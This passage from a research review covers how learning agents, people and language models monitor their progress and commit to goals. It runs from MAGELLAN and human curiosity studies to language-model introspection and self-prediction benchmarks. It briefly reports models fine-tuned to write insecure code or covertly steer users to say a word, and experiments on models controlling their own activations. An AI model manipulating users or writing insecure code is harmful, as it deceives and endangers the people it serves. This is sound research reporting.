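The first experiment tested the estimates alone, over 50,000 training episodes with 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 goals. As a reference, Gaven and colleagues used EK-Eval-ALP, which tested the agent 2,048 times per group every 1,000 episodes. MAGELLAN's error was similar to that of the methods with expert groups and smaller than Online-ALP's, and it needed no test episodes. Eval-ALP required too much computation to run, so the researchers assumed that its error was zero. They also averaged MAGELLAN's estimates over each group before measuring the error, so this experiment doesn't show how well MAGELLAN distinguishes between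 goals of the same type.

In the second experiment, agents used the estimates to choose which of 25,000 goals to practise over 500,000 episodes, with eight runs per method. MAGELLAN was the only method without expert groups to reach at least 90% success on all four types of achievable goal. The Online-ALP agents never mastered carnivores. They mostly chose goals they had already encountered and got stuck on one type before moving to the next.

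EK-Online-ALP learned faster than MAGELLAN because it explored more efficiently. When MAGELLAN explores, it picks at random from all goals, so only about one exploratory episode in 1,000 involves growing a carnivore. EK-Online-ALP first picks one of its five goal groups at random, which raises the figure to one in five.

These results are better evidence for self-monitoring than Xie's, which could be due to a larger network. MAGELLAN's estimator has its own adapter and affects behaviour only through the choice of goals, so MAGELLAN's advantage over random goal selection can't come from extra capacity in the policy.

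The separate adapter also improved learning. When the policy and the estimator shared an adapter, agents mastered everything except carnivores, which the estimator classified as impossible. Such an error can sustain itself, because an agent that predicts constant failure at a goal detects no progress on it and practises it only by chance. Agents also mastered everything except carnivores when only the policy's training could change the shared adapter. When the estimator used the original language model without an adapter, they got no further than plants. The model's general knowledge was evidently not enough, and its representation of the goals had to change as the agent learned. In the run that the researchers mapped, the representations had no visible structure before training. Afterwards, goals of the same type lay close together, and the impossible ones were grouped by the missing object,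 such as water.

### Goals the agent has never seen

Gaven and colleagues also compared predicted and actual success on goals held out from training. The average errors over the whole of training were:

| Type of goal | MAGELLAN | Online-ALP | EK-Online-ALP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Grow a plant | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| Grow a herbivore | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
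| Grow a carnivore | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| Mean | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.09 |

Online-ALP predicts a competence of 0 for any goal the agent has not practised. This was exactly right for carnivores only because its agents never learned to grow them. MAGELLAN and EK-Online-ALP both overestimated their agents' competence on unseen carnivore goals, so their predictions were least reliable for the hardest type of goal.

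The researchers tested adaptation by pausing one MAGELLAN training run every 50,000 episodes and replacing all the goals with unseen ones. They then continued training from each of the ten pauses with each method for another 50,000 episodes. At the first pause, the agent had stopped making progress on any goal, so the estimates gave it no guidance. EK-Online-ALP found new learnable goals soonest. After 150,000 episodes, the agent was improving quickly at some carnivore goals. MAGELLAN predicted progress on similar goals in the new set and did about as well as EK-Online-ALP, whereas Online-ALP started again from 0.

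At the later pauses, the agent had little left to learn. Agents that switched to Online-ALP or random selection then got worse and did not recover during the test, while those using the other two methods kept their high success rates. All ten tests began from a single run. The new goals were also of the same types as the old ones, so the tests don't show how an agent would handle an unfamiliar kind of goal.

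A later study gives some reason for caution about that case. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten language models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. They used a similar method, with an adapter and a simple read-out from the model's internal state. Before training, the confidence that the models stated in words barely correlated with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.73.

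The predictions tracked accuracy on questions close to the training data. On more distant questions, they more closely matched the model's consistency, or how strongly it favoured one answer, whether right or wrong. A robot with the same flaw would predict success in an unfamiliar building because it always chose the same corridor, even if that corridor was a dead end. Yax and colleagues studied factual recall, so their finding may not apply to agents that act.

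### Learning progress in people

*Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) examined whether people choose what to practise in a similar way. Its 382 online participants guessed which of two foods a cartoon monster liked, and were immediately told whether they were right. The monsters came from four families. In the first two, a single feature determined the food, although the second family also varied in an irrelevant feature. In the third, the food depended on a combination of two features. In the fourth, it was random, so nobody could learn it.

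After 15 compulsory trials with each family, participants had 250 trials in which they chose freely among the families. The researchers asked 196 of them to learn as much as possible about all four families and told them to expect a test. They gave the other 186 no objective. The group expecting a test spent 37% of its free trials on the random family, and the other group spent 23%.

Ten and colleagues modelled the appeal of each family as

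U = w₁ × PC + w₂ × LP

PC is the share of correct guesses in the person's last 15 trials with that family, and LP is the difference in this share between the earlier and later parts of those trials. The weights w₁ and w₂ differ from person to person. After a penalty for its extra parameter, this model fit people's choices better than models with only one of the two terms. This was true for 71% of the group expecting a test and 74% of the other group. These figures leave out 17 people who did not master any family.

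This is good evidence that changes in performance affect what people choose to practise, but not everyone was drawn to progress. The average normalised weight on learning progress (LP) was only 0.06 in one group and 0.08 in the other, with a standard deviation of about 0.64, so many people probably had negative weights and tended to avoid families where they were improving.

People whose choices depended mainly on progress learned more. Of this group, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those drawn mainly to families with a low success rate. After about 80 trials, the second group increasingly chose the random family over the hardest learnable one. The researchers did not assign people to these strategies, so other differences between the groups could explain part of the gap.

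In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues found a related pattern with noisy but learnable sequences of events. People were more likely to stay in an environment while they were making more progress there. Expected progress and novelty influenced where they went next. Chartouny and colleagues think new experiments are needed to tell the definitions of learning progress apart.

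### When the fastest progress is the wrong guide

Some goals are worth practising because of what they make possible later. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel, 2026) sets out conditions under which an agent should simply practise the goal where it expects to improve most. All the goals must be equally important, and practising one must not change performance on the others or how much the agent can learn afterwards. The last condition fails for the delivery robot if it has to master the lift before it can start learning the upstairs doors. Past progress also gives no basis for choosing among goals that the agent has never achieved.

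Their method asks a language model, before training, which goals would help with which others. It also asks what an agent should be able to do before it attempts each goal. In simplified form, the score for practising a goal is

score = progress × (importance + α × downstream benefit)

where α sets how much the later benefit counts. Suppose the robot's progress is 0.1 on the lift and 0.3 on the ramp, both have an importance of 1, and α is 1. If the lift has a downstream benefit of 4 and the ramp has none, the lift scores 0.5 and the ramp 0.3, so the robot practises the lift first.

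Pappalardo and colleagues tested this with 256 goals in Craftax, a game of exploration, crafting and survival. In one set of experiments, only one target goal counted. Agents using the new method reached an average success rate of 79% at placing a furnace, 44% at reaching the dungeon and 17% at collecting 64 pieces of wood. With absolute learning progress alone, the rates were 0%, 2% and 0%. On a fourth target, defeating a skeleton, the two methods finished level but the new one learned faster. The contrast is partly due to the design, because the simpler method gave no weight to progress on other goals and so did not favour those that would help the agent reach the target.

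When all 256 goals counted equally, the two methods performed equally well for agents limited to basic actions. For agents that could reuse learned skills as subroutines, the new method raised average success from 25.5% to 31.3%. The comparison did not include MAGELLAN, which detects transfer after it has happened, when the estimates for related goals change together, but doesn't predict that learning one skill will make others learnable.

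### Achievable goals and worthwhile goals

MAGELLAN selects one goal per episode and keeps it until the episode ends. *HERAKLES* (Carta, Gaven and colleagues, 2025), a related system, uses estimates of competence within an episode. A language model divides a goal into subgoals, which a simpler controller carries out. The language model can select only subgoals that the controller is likely to achieve, and more become available as the controller learns.

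Neither system estimates whether a goal is worth achieving. If the delivery robot were improving equally fast at delivering parcels and at blocking the lift, MAGELLAN's rule would have it practise both equally often. Once its competence at every goal had stopped changing, the rule would not favour deliveries over any other goal. People do consider whether a goal is worthwhile. *A goal-centric outlook on learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023) gives the example of someone who decides to become a doctor partly because of the expected salary. Pappalardo and colleagues' importance weights could represent such a judgement, but the researchers set them themselves.

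MAGELLAN's designers also supplied the list of goals and the test for success. *Is this machine playing?* notes that in curiosity-driven agents generally, an engineered signal defines what counts as progress. *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning* (2025) distinguishes metacognitive learning that an agent does itself from learning that a human-programmed mechanism imposes on it. MAGELLAN combines the two, because the agent learns from experience to predict its own competence, but a fixed formula determines how those predictions affect its choice of goals.

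## When to keep a goal and when to drop it

MAGELLAN keeps each goal until the episode ends, so it never has to decide whether to abandon one halfway. An agent that works without episodes has to make that decision. The delivery robot may waste time turning round if it reconsiders its goal at every junction, but if it never reconsiders, it will carry on to door 14 even when a far more valuable job is available. It has to shield its goal from distraction and still notice when another goal has become better. Most measurements of this trade-off come from people, who tend to keep their goals for too long.

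### Filling a fishing net

In *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention*, Holton, Grohn and colleagues (2024) had 30 people play a game in which they filled nets with seafood. On each turn, the screen showed how much crab, octopus and fish was on offer, and the player added one of them to the net. A net could hold only one kind, so a player who switched from crab to fish lost all the crab. Only a full net earned money. The offers drifted from turn to turn and sometimes jumped or collapsed, so a player could earn more by emptying a half-full net and starting again.

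The researchers compared the players with four models. The best-fitting one simulates many possible futures for the offers and picks the kind of seafood that will fill the net soonest on average. It matched people's choices better than simpler rules did, such as taking the largest offer, but people were slower to abandon a net. The researchers measured each person's bias toward staying as how much better switching had to be, according to the model, before the person was as likely to switch as to stay. The test statistic (Z = 4.78) is the largest that a sample of 30 can produce, which means all 30 people had a positive bias. The bias also grew as the net filled.

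A player collecting crab might switch because crab had become scarce, which the researchers call frustration, or because fish had become plentiful, which they call temptation. Both had less effect as the net filled, but the effect of temptation shrank faster. Players close to filling a net with crab still reacted more to a shortage of crab than to an abundance of fish.

A second session tested whether attention could explain this. Before each turn, pictures of the three creatures appeared for half a second in random places, and players then clicked where each had been, which had no effect on the game. They located the creature they were collecting more quickly and accurately than the others, and their accuracy for it improved the longer they had pursued it. Players with a larger gap in accuracy between that creature and the others also persisted more in the game (correlation 0.50, 95% confidence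 interval 0.17 to 0.73).

Brain scans showed that, between decisions, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes, tracked how full the net was. People whose vmPFC activity tracked this more strongly had a larger bias towards persisting (0.46) and paid more attention to their current goal (0.48).

To test whether the region contributes to commitment, Holton and colleagues gave the game to patients with brain damage and analysed the results of 23. Four had damage at the spot the scans had identified. Their bias was 3.79 lower than that of the other patients and 2.97 lower than that of healthy people of similar age. These differences are apparently in turns, because the model scores options by the number of turns needed to fill the net. The scanned players took about seven turns to fill a net. A separate search of the whole brain picked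 out the same four patients and one more. These five filled their nets faster than the other patients and about as fast as healthy people.

This is better evidence of a causal role than the scans provide, but it comes from four or five people. The role of attention is less certain, because the researchers measured attention but did not manipulate it.

### Progress as momentum

Players of the fishing game lost their catch when they switched, so a dislike of wasting past effort may explain some of their reluctance. Aenugu and O'Doherty (2025) removed this penalty in *Building momentum*. Their players collected sets of seven tokens (cats, hats or cars) and kept every token when they switched. Only complete sets earned points. In each round, players chose which kind of token to try for. One kind was easier to get than the others for 30 rounds, for example with an 80% chance instead of 20%, and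 then another kind became the easy one.

Suppose a player needs two more hats, at a 20% chance per round, or five more cats, at 80%. The hats will take 10 rounds on average and the cats just over 6, so the player should collect cats first. But when the fullest set was not the best prospect, people more often chose it anyway. As a result, they completed fewer sets than a prospective agent, which estimates the probabilities and works out which set it can complete soonest. When players knew the odds, but not which token was the easy one, the bias towards the fullest set shrank but did not disappear.

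Aenugu and O’Doherty suggest that people value a goal by its momentum, which is the progress made so far multiplied by the speed of progress:

Q = v·m + b

Here m is the fraction of the goal already complete, v is a learned estimate of speed, and b is an adjustment for each goal that lets its value change even when m is zero. After each round, the model calculates a prediction error and uses it to update v and b:

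δ = γ·Q(after) − Q(before)

v ← v + α·δ·m

b ← b + α·δ

Suppose the delivery robot has delivered five of the ten parcels in a batch, so m is 0.5. With the model's starting values of v = 0.5 and b = 0.1, and with γ = 0.95 and α = 0.4, the batch has a value of 0.35. If the next delivery succeeds, m rises to 0.6 and δ is 0.95 × 0.40 − 0.35 = 0.03. If it fails, δ is −0.0175 and the value drops by only 2.5%, to 0.341. After ten failures in a row, the value is still 0.27. A robot that estimated its success rate directly, with the same learning rate, would lower an estimate of 80% to 29% after two failures.

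The main rivals to this model were:

- the prospective agent, with learning rates and discounting fitted to each person
- a hybrid that mixed the prospective agent's values with a preference for the fullest set
- a model called TD-persistence, which finds the kind of token that is easiest to get and sticks with it

All these models included a switching cost and a tendency to repeat earlier choices, so the momentum model could fit better only by explaining something beyond habit. It fitted best in all four experiments, both on measures that penalise extra parameters and on choices held back from the fitting. It fitted better than TD-persistence for 72% of the 44 people in the first experiment and 58% of the 67 people who knew the odds. In that second group, the people whom TD-persistence described better completed more sets.

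The prospective and hybrid models also reproduced the main patterns reasonably well. To distinguish them from the momentum model, the researchers gave 39 people sets that required four cats, six hats or eight cars. A player with two cats and six cars needs two more tokens to complete either set, but the cat set is 50% complete and the car set is 75% complete. The fitted prospective model favoured the short cat set in every condition, but people and the momentum model did not. The momentum model did not predict that people would choose hats less often when the odds were similar. It is the best of the models tested, but it doesn't describe everyone.

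The comparison with physics is loose. Progress stands in for mass, which makes an object's speed harder to change, but the update to v is multiplied by m, so the estimated speed changes more when progress is large. The model persists with a goal because progress gives the goal a high value and because it learns slowly from failure. On long goals, success can oddly lower the estimated speed. If the batch had 100 parcels and b were zero, this would happen with every success after about the 19th, because each parcel would add too little progress to outweigh the discounting.

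Momentum takes little computation because the agent doesn't have to simulate the future. In Aenugu and O'Doherty's simulations, an agent using momentum did almost as well as the prospective agent when the odds changed gradually, but fell behind when they reversed abruptly. In *Building agency*, a thesis defended in May 2026, Aenugu (2027) treats momentum as an approximation of the time left until a goal is complete and extends it to goals with subgoals.

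### Choosing a goal and pursuing it

The momentum model values a goal in the same way before and after the agent commits to it. "Rubicon" models, named after the river that Caesar crossed with no way back, separate the phases before and after commitment. In the one proposed by Randall O'Reilly and colleagues, each phase has its own value function, so people weigh costs and benefits before committing and consider mainly progress afterwards.

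Suppose the robot earns 10 points for a delivery and loses 6 for the driving, for a net value of 4. A repair earns 12 points but loses 9 for the driving, for a net value of 3, so the robot chooses the delivery. Halfway there, finishing the delivery would lose it only 3 more points, so the delivery is now worth 7. Then someone opens a gate that reduces the penalty for driving to the workshop to 4, so the repair is now worth 8. If the robot still compared net values, it would switch to the repair. If it judges actions by progress towards the delivery, it carries on, because turning towards the workshop counts as a step backwards. The repair's one-point advantage doesn't change its choice, even though a one-point difference decided it at the start. A blocked corridor would still affect the robot, because it would stop making progress.

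In their review *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* (2025), Holton, Niv and O'Reilly describe evidence that choosing a goal is enough to create commitment to it. Chu and Schulz (2022) had adults and children choose between two goals and told them the costs either before or after they chose. Those who learned the costs after choosing tended strongly to keep their choice, although they had invested nothing in it.

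Other findings fit the two-phase theory less well. According to the same review, people in one study selected goals by habit and saved their careful planning for how to reach them. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people weigh drawbacks most carefully before committing. A strict Rubicon model also cannot explain how people drop goals, as players of both games did. In the fishing game, temptation lost its influence gradually, which suggests a change in weights rather than a sudden switch between phases. The brain regions involved in the two phases may also overlap, since *Prefrontal modulation of striatal engagement*, a 2026 review, associates the vmPFC with both goal selection and goal commitment.

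Holton, Niv and O'Reilly suggest that people may monitor their current goal and reconsider it when it falls below some standard, such as a long-run average or an expected rate of progress. Similar rules describe well how animals decide when to leave a patch of food. A robot that usually earns 1 point a minute could keep its current job as long as it expected to earn at least that much. It would respond to a broken lift but miss a valuable new job in another corridor, much as the metacognitive loop misses a faster lift. The robot would also need a separate way to interrupt its job for urgent needs, such as recharging a nearly flat battery.

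### The uses of stubbornness

In both games, people lost points by persisting. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly argue that the same tendency can be useful in everyday life, where thinking takes effort and a choice can have consequences for years.

Committing to a goal saves computation. With twenty jobs open, an uncommitted robot has to estimate the value of all twenty at every junction, while a committed one only has to find its way to the job it has chosen. People can also keep a goal fixed and still be flexible about how they reach it. Someone who has decided to make lasagne may drive to a second shop for the pasta before considering another recipe. Agents have another reason to persist when others have planned around their goals. If a second robot is holding the lift for the first, a change of goal wastes the time of both.

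Commitment can also protect a decision from temptation. People often prefer a larger, later reward to a smaller, earlier one while both are distant, but change their minds when the smaller one is close. This happens under hyperbolic discounting, where the value of a reward R after a delay D is R/(1 + kD). If k is 1 per minute, 6 points available in 1 minute are worth 3, and 10 points available in 3 minutes are worth 2.5, so the person prefers the smaller reward. Five minutes earlier, the values were 0.86 and 1.11, so the person preferred the larger one. Someone who commits early and then ignores the smaller reward gets the 10 points. The evidence that goals suppress temptation in this way is still limited. In one study, people reminded of a goal such as studying were slower to recognise a tempting word such as "basketball".

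A goal can also sustain effort when rewards are rare. People may take up football to get exercise or see their friends, but during a match they try to score, which is much easier to act on. If the robot earned a reward only for a complete batch of 50 parcels, treating each parcel as progress would give it feedback long before it finished the batch. But an agent may keep pursuing a goal that no longer serves its purpose. The robot might go on completing the batch after the customer has cancelled it.

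These are plausible reasons why evolution or learning might favour persistence, but they don't show that people persist by the right amount. If commitment is adaptive, it should be stronger where distractions are common or information is hard to get. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly say it is an open question whether people adjust their commitment in this way.

### When a threshold pays

Errors in the robot's estimates and a penalty for switching are enough to justify some persistence. Suppose another job comes up while the robot is on its way to door 14. Compared with finishing the delivery, the new job is worth 12 points more in 10% of cases, 3 points more in 30% and 3 points less in 60%. The robot's estimate of this difference is either exact or, in the noisy case, equally likely to be 4 points too high or 4 too low. The penalty for switching is either zero or 4 points, for the time and charge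 the robot uses turning round.

The table gives the average gain from three rules, compared with never switching. Under these rules, the robot switches when the new job's estimated advantage, before subtracting the switching cost, is above 0, 5 or 10 points respectively.

| Error in the estimate | Switching cost | Switch above 0 | Switch above 5 | Switch above 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.10 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
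| None | 4 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 4 points | 0 | 0.75 | 1.65 | 0.60 |
| 4 points | 4 | −1.45 | 0.65 | 0.40 |

Always taking the job with the best current estimate works best only when estimates are exact and switching loses no points. With exact estimates, the robot should switch only when the new job is better by more than the points lost in switching. Estimation errors raise this threshold, because a job that is really 3 points worse looks 1 point better half the time. In the last row, the robot that follows the best estimate switches in 55% of cases and would do better if it never switched.

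The best threshold in that row lies between 7 and 8, well above the 4 points lost by switching, and gives an average gain of 0.80. An estimate of 7 always comes from a job that is really worth only 3 points more, which is less than the switch loses. A threshold can also be too high, especially if large gains are common. If the new job were worth 12 points more in 40% of cases and 3 points less in the rest, a threshold of 5 would give an average gain of 3.2 points and a threshold of 10 only 1.6.

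Repeated choices make the problem worse. Suppose two jobs are equally good and the robot makes a fresh error of 4 points, in either direction, at every junction. If it always chooses the job with the higher estimate, it switches jobs at half the junctions, losing an average of 2 points per junction, and may finish neither job. With a threshold of 5 points, it never switches. The robot could also average its estimates over several junctions, which would reduce the errors and allow a lower threshold but make it slower to respond to a real change.

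Neither argument justifies the players' extra persistence in the fishing game. They could see the current offers exactly, and the model that outperformed them already accounted for the loss of the catch and the uncertainty of future offers. If their persistence was useful, it must have been for another reason, such as saving mental effort.

### What carries over to machines

The threshold calculation applies to any agent that incurs a penalty for switching goals and makes errors in its estimates. A machine can also run the momentum model, because it is an algorithm. However, Aenugu and O'Doherty simulated only the token game, so their results don't show how it would perform in a robot with long tasks and a changing list of goals.

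Some of the human evidence applies to artificial agents only by analogy. A robot has no vmPFC, and a designer can give it enough computing power to monitor several alternatives at once. An agent with a constant discount factor also doesn't reverse its preferences as a reward approaches. With γ at 0.9 per minute, it values 10 points in 3 minutes more than 6 points in 1 minute, and it would have preferred the 10 points five minutes earlier too. Such an agent doesn't need to protect its decisions from this kind of temptation, although it may face other interference, such as noisy estimates or, in language models, drift away from an assigned goal.

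Holton, Niv and O'Reilly leave open how to build human-like commitment into artificial agents that generate their own goals. A fixed threshold for switching goals would be easy to add, but the right value depends on how inaccurate the agent's estimates tend to be, which may vary from goal to goal. The delivery robot could measure this by recording what it expected to earn from each job and comparing that with what it earned. It would then be monitoring its own judgement and using the result to control how readily it changes goals.

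## What language models know about their own objectives

A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, can answer questions about what it is trying to do, which a delivery robot cannot do even if it logs its own errors. Researchers have only recently begun to test whether these answers are true and whether they are connected to how the model behaves.

Developers first train a language model to predict text. Many then apply reinforcement learning, rewarding answers that people prefer or that pass an automatic check. The reward normally exists only during training. Once a model is in use, its objectives can take two forms: tendencies that training left in its weights, and instructions in the text it is processing. Suppose a language model drives the delivery robot. Its instructions are to deliver parcels, but training may also have left it with a preference for short trips that no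 instruction mentions.

The model might report this preference when asked, detect a change inside its own network, or predict that it will fail on the ramp. These are all forms of monitoring. The model exercises control if it then takes the lift because it expects to fail. A model could have any one of these abilities without the others.

Few studies test what language models know about their own goals. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,598 papers on reasoning in language models and found that the research rarely targets self-awareness or goal management. Most of the evidence on models' self-knowledge concerns their preferences, internal activity and factual accuracy.

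On its own, a correct self-description is weak evidence that a model has access to its own workings. A model trained on text about cautious chatbots can correctly describe itself as cautious without any such access. To show that access, an experiment has to test the model on something it could not infer from general knowledge.

### Describing a trained tendency

In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) gave models new tendencies by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on a smaller set of examples. In one case the examples showed a model making risky choices, but none described it as risk-seeking. When the researchers asked the model about its attitude to risk in a new conversation, without any examples, it reported the tendency with significant accuracy.

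Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of these settings with open models. They trained one model to prefer gambles to safe rewards, another to write insecure code, and others to play Make Me Say, a game in which the model tries to get a person to say a target word without using the word or letting the person guess it. They then asked the models direct questions, such as whether they write secure code. The table shows the share of answers they classified as self-aware, for the smallest kind of adapter on a single layer and for larger adapters throughout the network.

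| Trained behaviour | Smallest adapter, one layer | Larger adapters, all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | 100% | 100% |
| Insecure code | 85% | 82% |
| Make Me Say, target "ring" | 66% | 72% |
| Make Me Say, target "spring" | 56% | 68% |

Make Me Say comes closest to a goal, because the model works towards an outcome in the world. Its scores are the lowest, but they are well above chance on at least one question, in which the model has to pick which of ten words it is trying to get the user to say.

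Training may not have given these models any general ability to examine themselves. Bozoukov and colleagues reproduced the self-descriptions by adding one fixed pattern of numbers to the activity of the original network. The patterns for risk and for insecure code were almost unrelated, and swapping one for the other produced self-aware answers only 10% to 22% of the time. Training may push the network towards everything associated with risk, so that it picks gambles and also answers "risk" when asked about itself. The model would then describe itself correctly without inspecting its own choices.

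Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked for more detail than a single word could give. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the choices of 100 imaginary shoppers. "Macbeth", for example, always chose between two flats that differed in five attributes, such as ceiling height and natural light. Each shopper had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute, and chose the option with the higher score:

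score = w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂ + … + w₅·x₅

Here x₁ to x₅ are the option's attributes on a common scale. If Macbeth's weights are 80 for light and −30 for size, and the other attributes are equal, he takes a small bright flat over a large dark one. The models were given 50 choices per shopper but not the weights. Plunkett and colleagues used 50 further choices per shopper to infer the weights each model had learned. In separate conversations, they asked the model how heavily it was weighing each attribute. The table shows how well the reported weights correlated with the learned ones.

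| Source of the reported weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, before fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Model fine-tuned on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same model after training in accurate reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |

General knowledge about flats can't explain these results. Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones, and the original models, which had the same general knowledge, did little better than chance. The fine-tuned models also couldn't work out the weights by rereading their choices, because the choices and the reports were never in the same conversation. A correlation of 0.54 is still modest, since the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the learned weights. This rose to about 55% after the extra training.

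That extra training used correct reports for half the shoppers, and the researchers tested the models on the other half. The training also improved reports about new characters whose preferences the researchers had not trained into the models, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. The models could more easily have relied on general knowledge in this last test, because the weights reflected their own predictions of what each character would like.

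Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether the models introspect. Fine-tuning on choices may have produced accurate reports as a side effect, without introspection. The weights also belonged to imaginary shoppers, and the models learned them from examples instead of rewards. Nobody has used this method to show that a model can report an objective it acquired through reinforcement learning.

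### Detecting a change inside the network

Researchers can also change a model's internal state directly and ask whether it detects the change. Each layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, as it processes text. Researchers can find a pattern of activations that corresponds to a concept, such as text in capital letters, and add it while the model is working on something else. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses a prompt which states that a thought will be injected this way in half of the trials. In each trial, the model is asked whether it detects an injected thought and what the thought is about.

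Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models can sometimes identify the trials in which a concept was injected and name the concept. Claude Opus 4.1 did this, and some other models did it less often. The models could not have identified these trials from general knowledge. Opus 4.1 reported the injection before it had written anything about the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own text.

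The test needs trials without an injection to expose a model that always answers yes. Such a model would be right half the time, and it might even name the concept correctly, because adding the pattern for "ocean" presumably makes the word "ocean" more likely in whatever the model writes next. The evidence for detection is therefore the difference between how often a model answers yes with an injection and without one. The Anthropic paper also cautions that some of the detail in the model's answers, such as calling the injected thought "overly intense", may be embellishment that the prompt encouraged.

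*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a similar check to beliefs. The researchers tested whether Gemma and Llama models could report which belief was dominant in their internal activity, then altered that activity to see whether the reports changed too. They describe the results as preliminary evidence of monitoring. The intervention shows that the reports depend on the internal state and not just on the wording of the prompt. But a model's ordinary answers about the world also depend on its internal states, so this dependence alone doesn't show that the model represents the state as its own.

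### Steering internal activity

An agent that regulates its own goals would have to change its internal state as well as report it. To test whether language models can do this, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, borrowed neurofeedback, a technique in which people watch a live measure of their own brain activity and try to change it. They showed Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models sentences about moral and immoral behaviour, each labelled 0 or 1 according to the model's activations along one direction in the network.

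The model then had to label a new sentence, write a sentence to match a label, or shift its activations while processing a sentence the researchers had picked at random. It had some success at all three. It did best when the direction had a clear meaning, such as the one that best separated moral from immoral sentences. The model had much less effect on its activations when it could not choose the sentence.

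Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, object that the labelled examples reveal the answer. If every sentence with label 1 is about helping someone, any careful reader can write another one, and the model's activations will follow from the words. So they removed the examples and had four Llama and Qwen models repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns. After each turn, the model received a score based on its activations and had to maximise that score without knowing how it worked.

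In the tests on sentiment, some sessions rewarded activations typical of positive sentences, some rewarded the opposite, and some gave random scores. The activations drifted in the positive direction under all three conditions, so the drift was not a sign of control. A few differences between conditions were statistically significant, but they were small and did not hold across models and datasets.

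Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues separated a model's skill at the neurofeedback game from its access to its own activations in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (October 2026). In their first experiment, one model wrote sentences, a second model read them, and the first saw scores based on the second's activations. They tried all 25 pairings of five models, including each model with itself, and used 42 scoring rules, most of which had no obvious connection to the text's meaning.

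Two models could move their own scores considerably by the twentieth turn: Gemma-4-31B by 24 points and Qwen3.5-27B by 11, on a scale where 100 points covers almost the whole normal range. But they moved other models' scores by similar amounts. No model did significantly better on itself than expected from its general skill at the game, so there was no sign that access to its own activations helped it choose sentences.

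In the second experiment, Baldelli and colleagues fixed the sentence and added five more models. They compared the effect of real scores with that of random scores when the instruction was to raise the score and when it was to lower it. If real scores raise the measure by 1.5 points under the instruction to raise it and lower the measure by 0.5 points under the instruction to lower it, the difference is 2 points.

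Seven of the ten models showed no control. Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B showed small but consistent differences of up to 2 points. Because the sentence never changed, these three must have altered how they processed it. That is better evidence of control over internal activity than the earlier studies provide, although the effect is less than a tenth of what Gemma achieved by choosing its words. All ten were open models with 9 to 32 billion parameters, so larger models may differ. The scoring rules were also unrelated to goals.

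### Predicting success

An agent choosing a goal also needs to know which goals it can reach. MAGELLAN's agent learned to predict this with a separate estimator, whereas most studies of language models ask the model itself.

*Looking Inward* (2024) tested whether models can predict their own behaviour by training them to predict properties of how they would respond to a prompt. Each model predicted its own behaviour better than other models trained on the same data could. This controls well for general knowledge, because the other models had the same information about the first model's behaviour. Plunkett and colleagues point out that a model could do this by silently working out its response and then reading off the property, which is a limited kind of introspection. Predicting an answer is also easier than predicting whether it will be right.

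*MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tested how well 16 models from eight developers predict their own success, and how those predictions affect their behaviour. The benchmark has 5,000 questions in eight subjects, plus tasks that combine two subjects. On 112 combined tasks that covered every pair of subjects, every model's average confidence was above 73%, but no model got more than 54% right.

Wang measures this failure as the prediction error on a combined task minus the prediction error on the task's main subject alone. If a model expects to succeed on 80% of combined tasks but succeeds on 30%, its error is 0.5. If its error on the main subject is 0.1, the excess is 0.4. The 16 models had excesses between 0.43 and 0.76, so even a model with fairly accurate expectations in each subject could badly misjudge a task that needed both. The robot would similarly know its success rate on ramps and its success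 rate with heavy parcels, but not its success rate with heavy parcels on ramps.

Self-knowledge also transferred poorly. Wang gave 11 models tasks that required a skill without naming it, and compared the models' confidence with their accuracy in the relevant subject. The average correlation was between 0.02 and 0.18. Because Wang averaged absolute values, chance alone would produce a figure above zero, so the true relationship may be weaker.

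Another of Wang's measures, the "MIRROR gap", deserves less weight. It is the absolute difference between a model's accuracy when it bets on its answers and its accuracy when it answers freely, so it cannot be negative, and it does not involve confidence. Wang nevertheless interprets the positive gap found for every model as overconfidence. MIRROR also does not rule out general knowledge as the source of whatever self-knowledge the models have. A model might be less confident about arithmetic only because its training text described language models as bad at it.

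### Acting on self-knowledge

MIRROR's most useful experiment supplied the self-knowledge from outside. Wang gave the models 597 tasks in which they could answer, use a tool or hand over to a person. Each task had two components from different subjects. Wang counted a "confident failure" whenever a model went ahead with a component in one of its weak subjects and got it wrong. There were four conditions:

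| Condition | Confident failures in weak subjects |
|---|---|
| No information about past performance | 60.0% |
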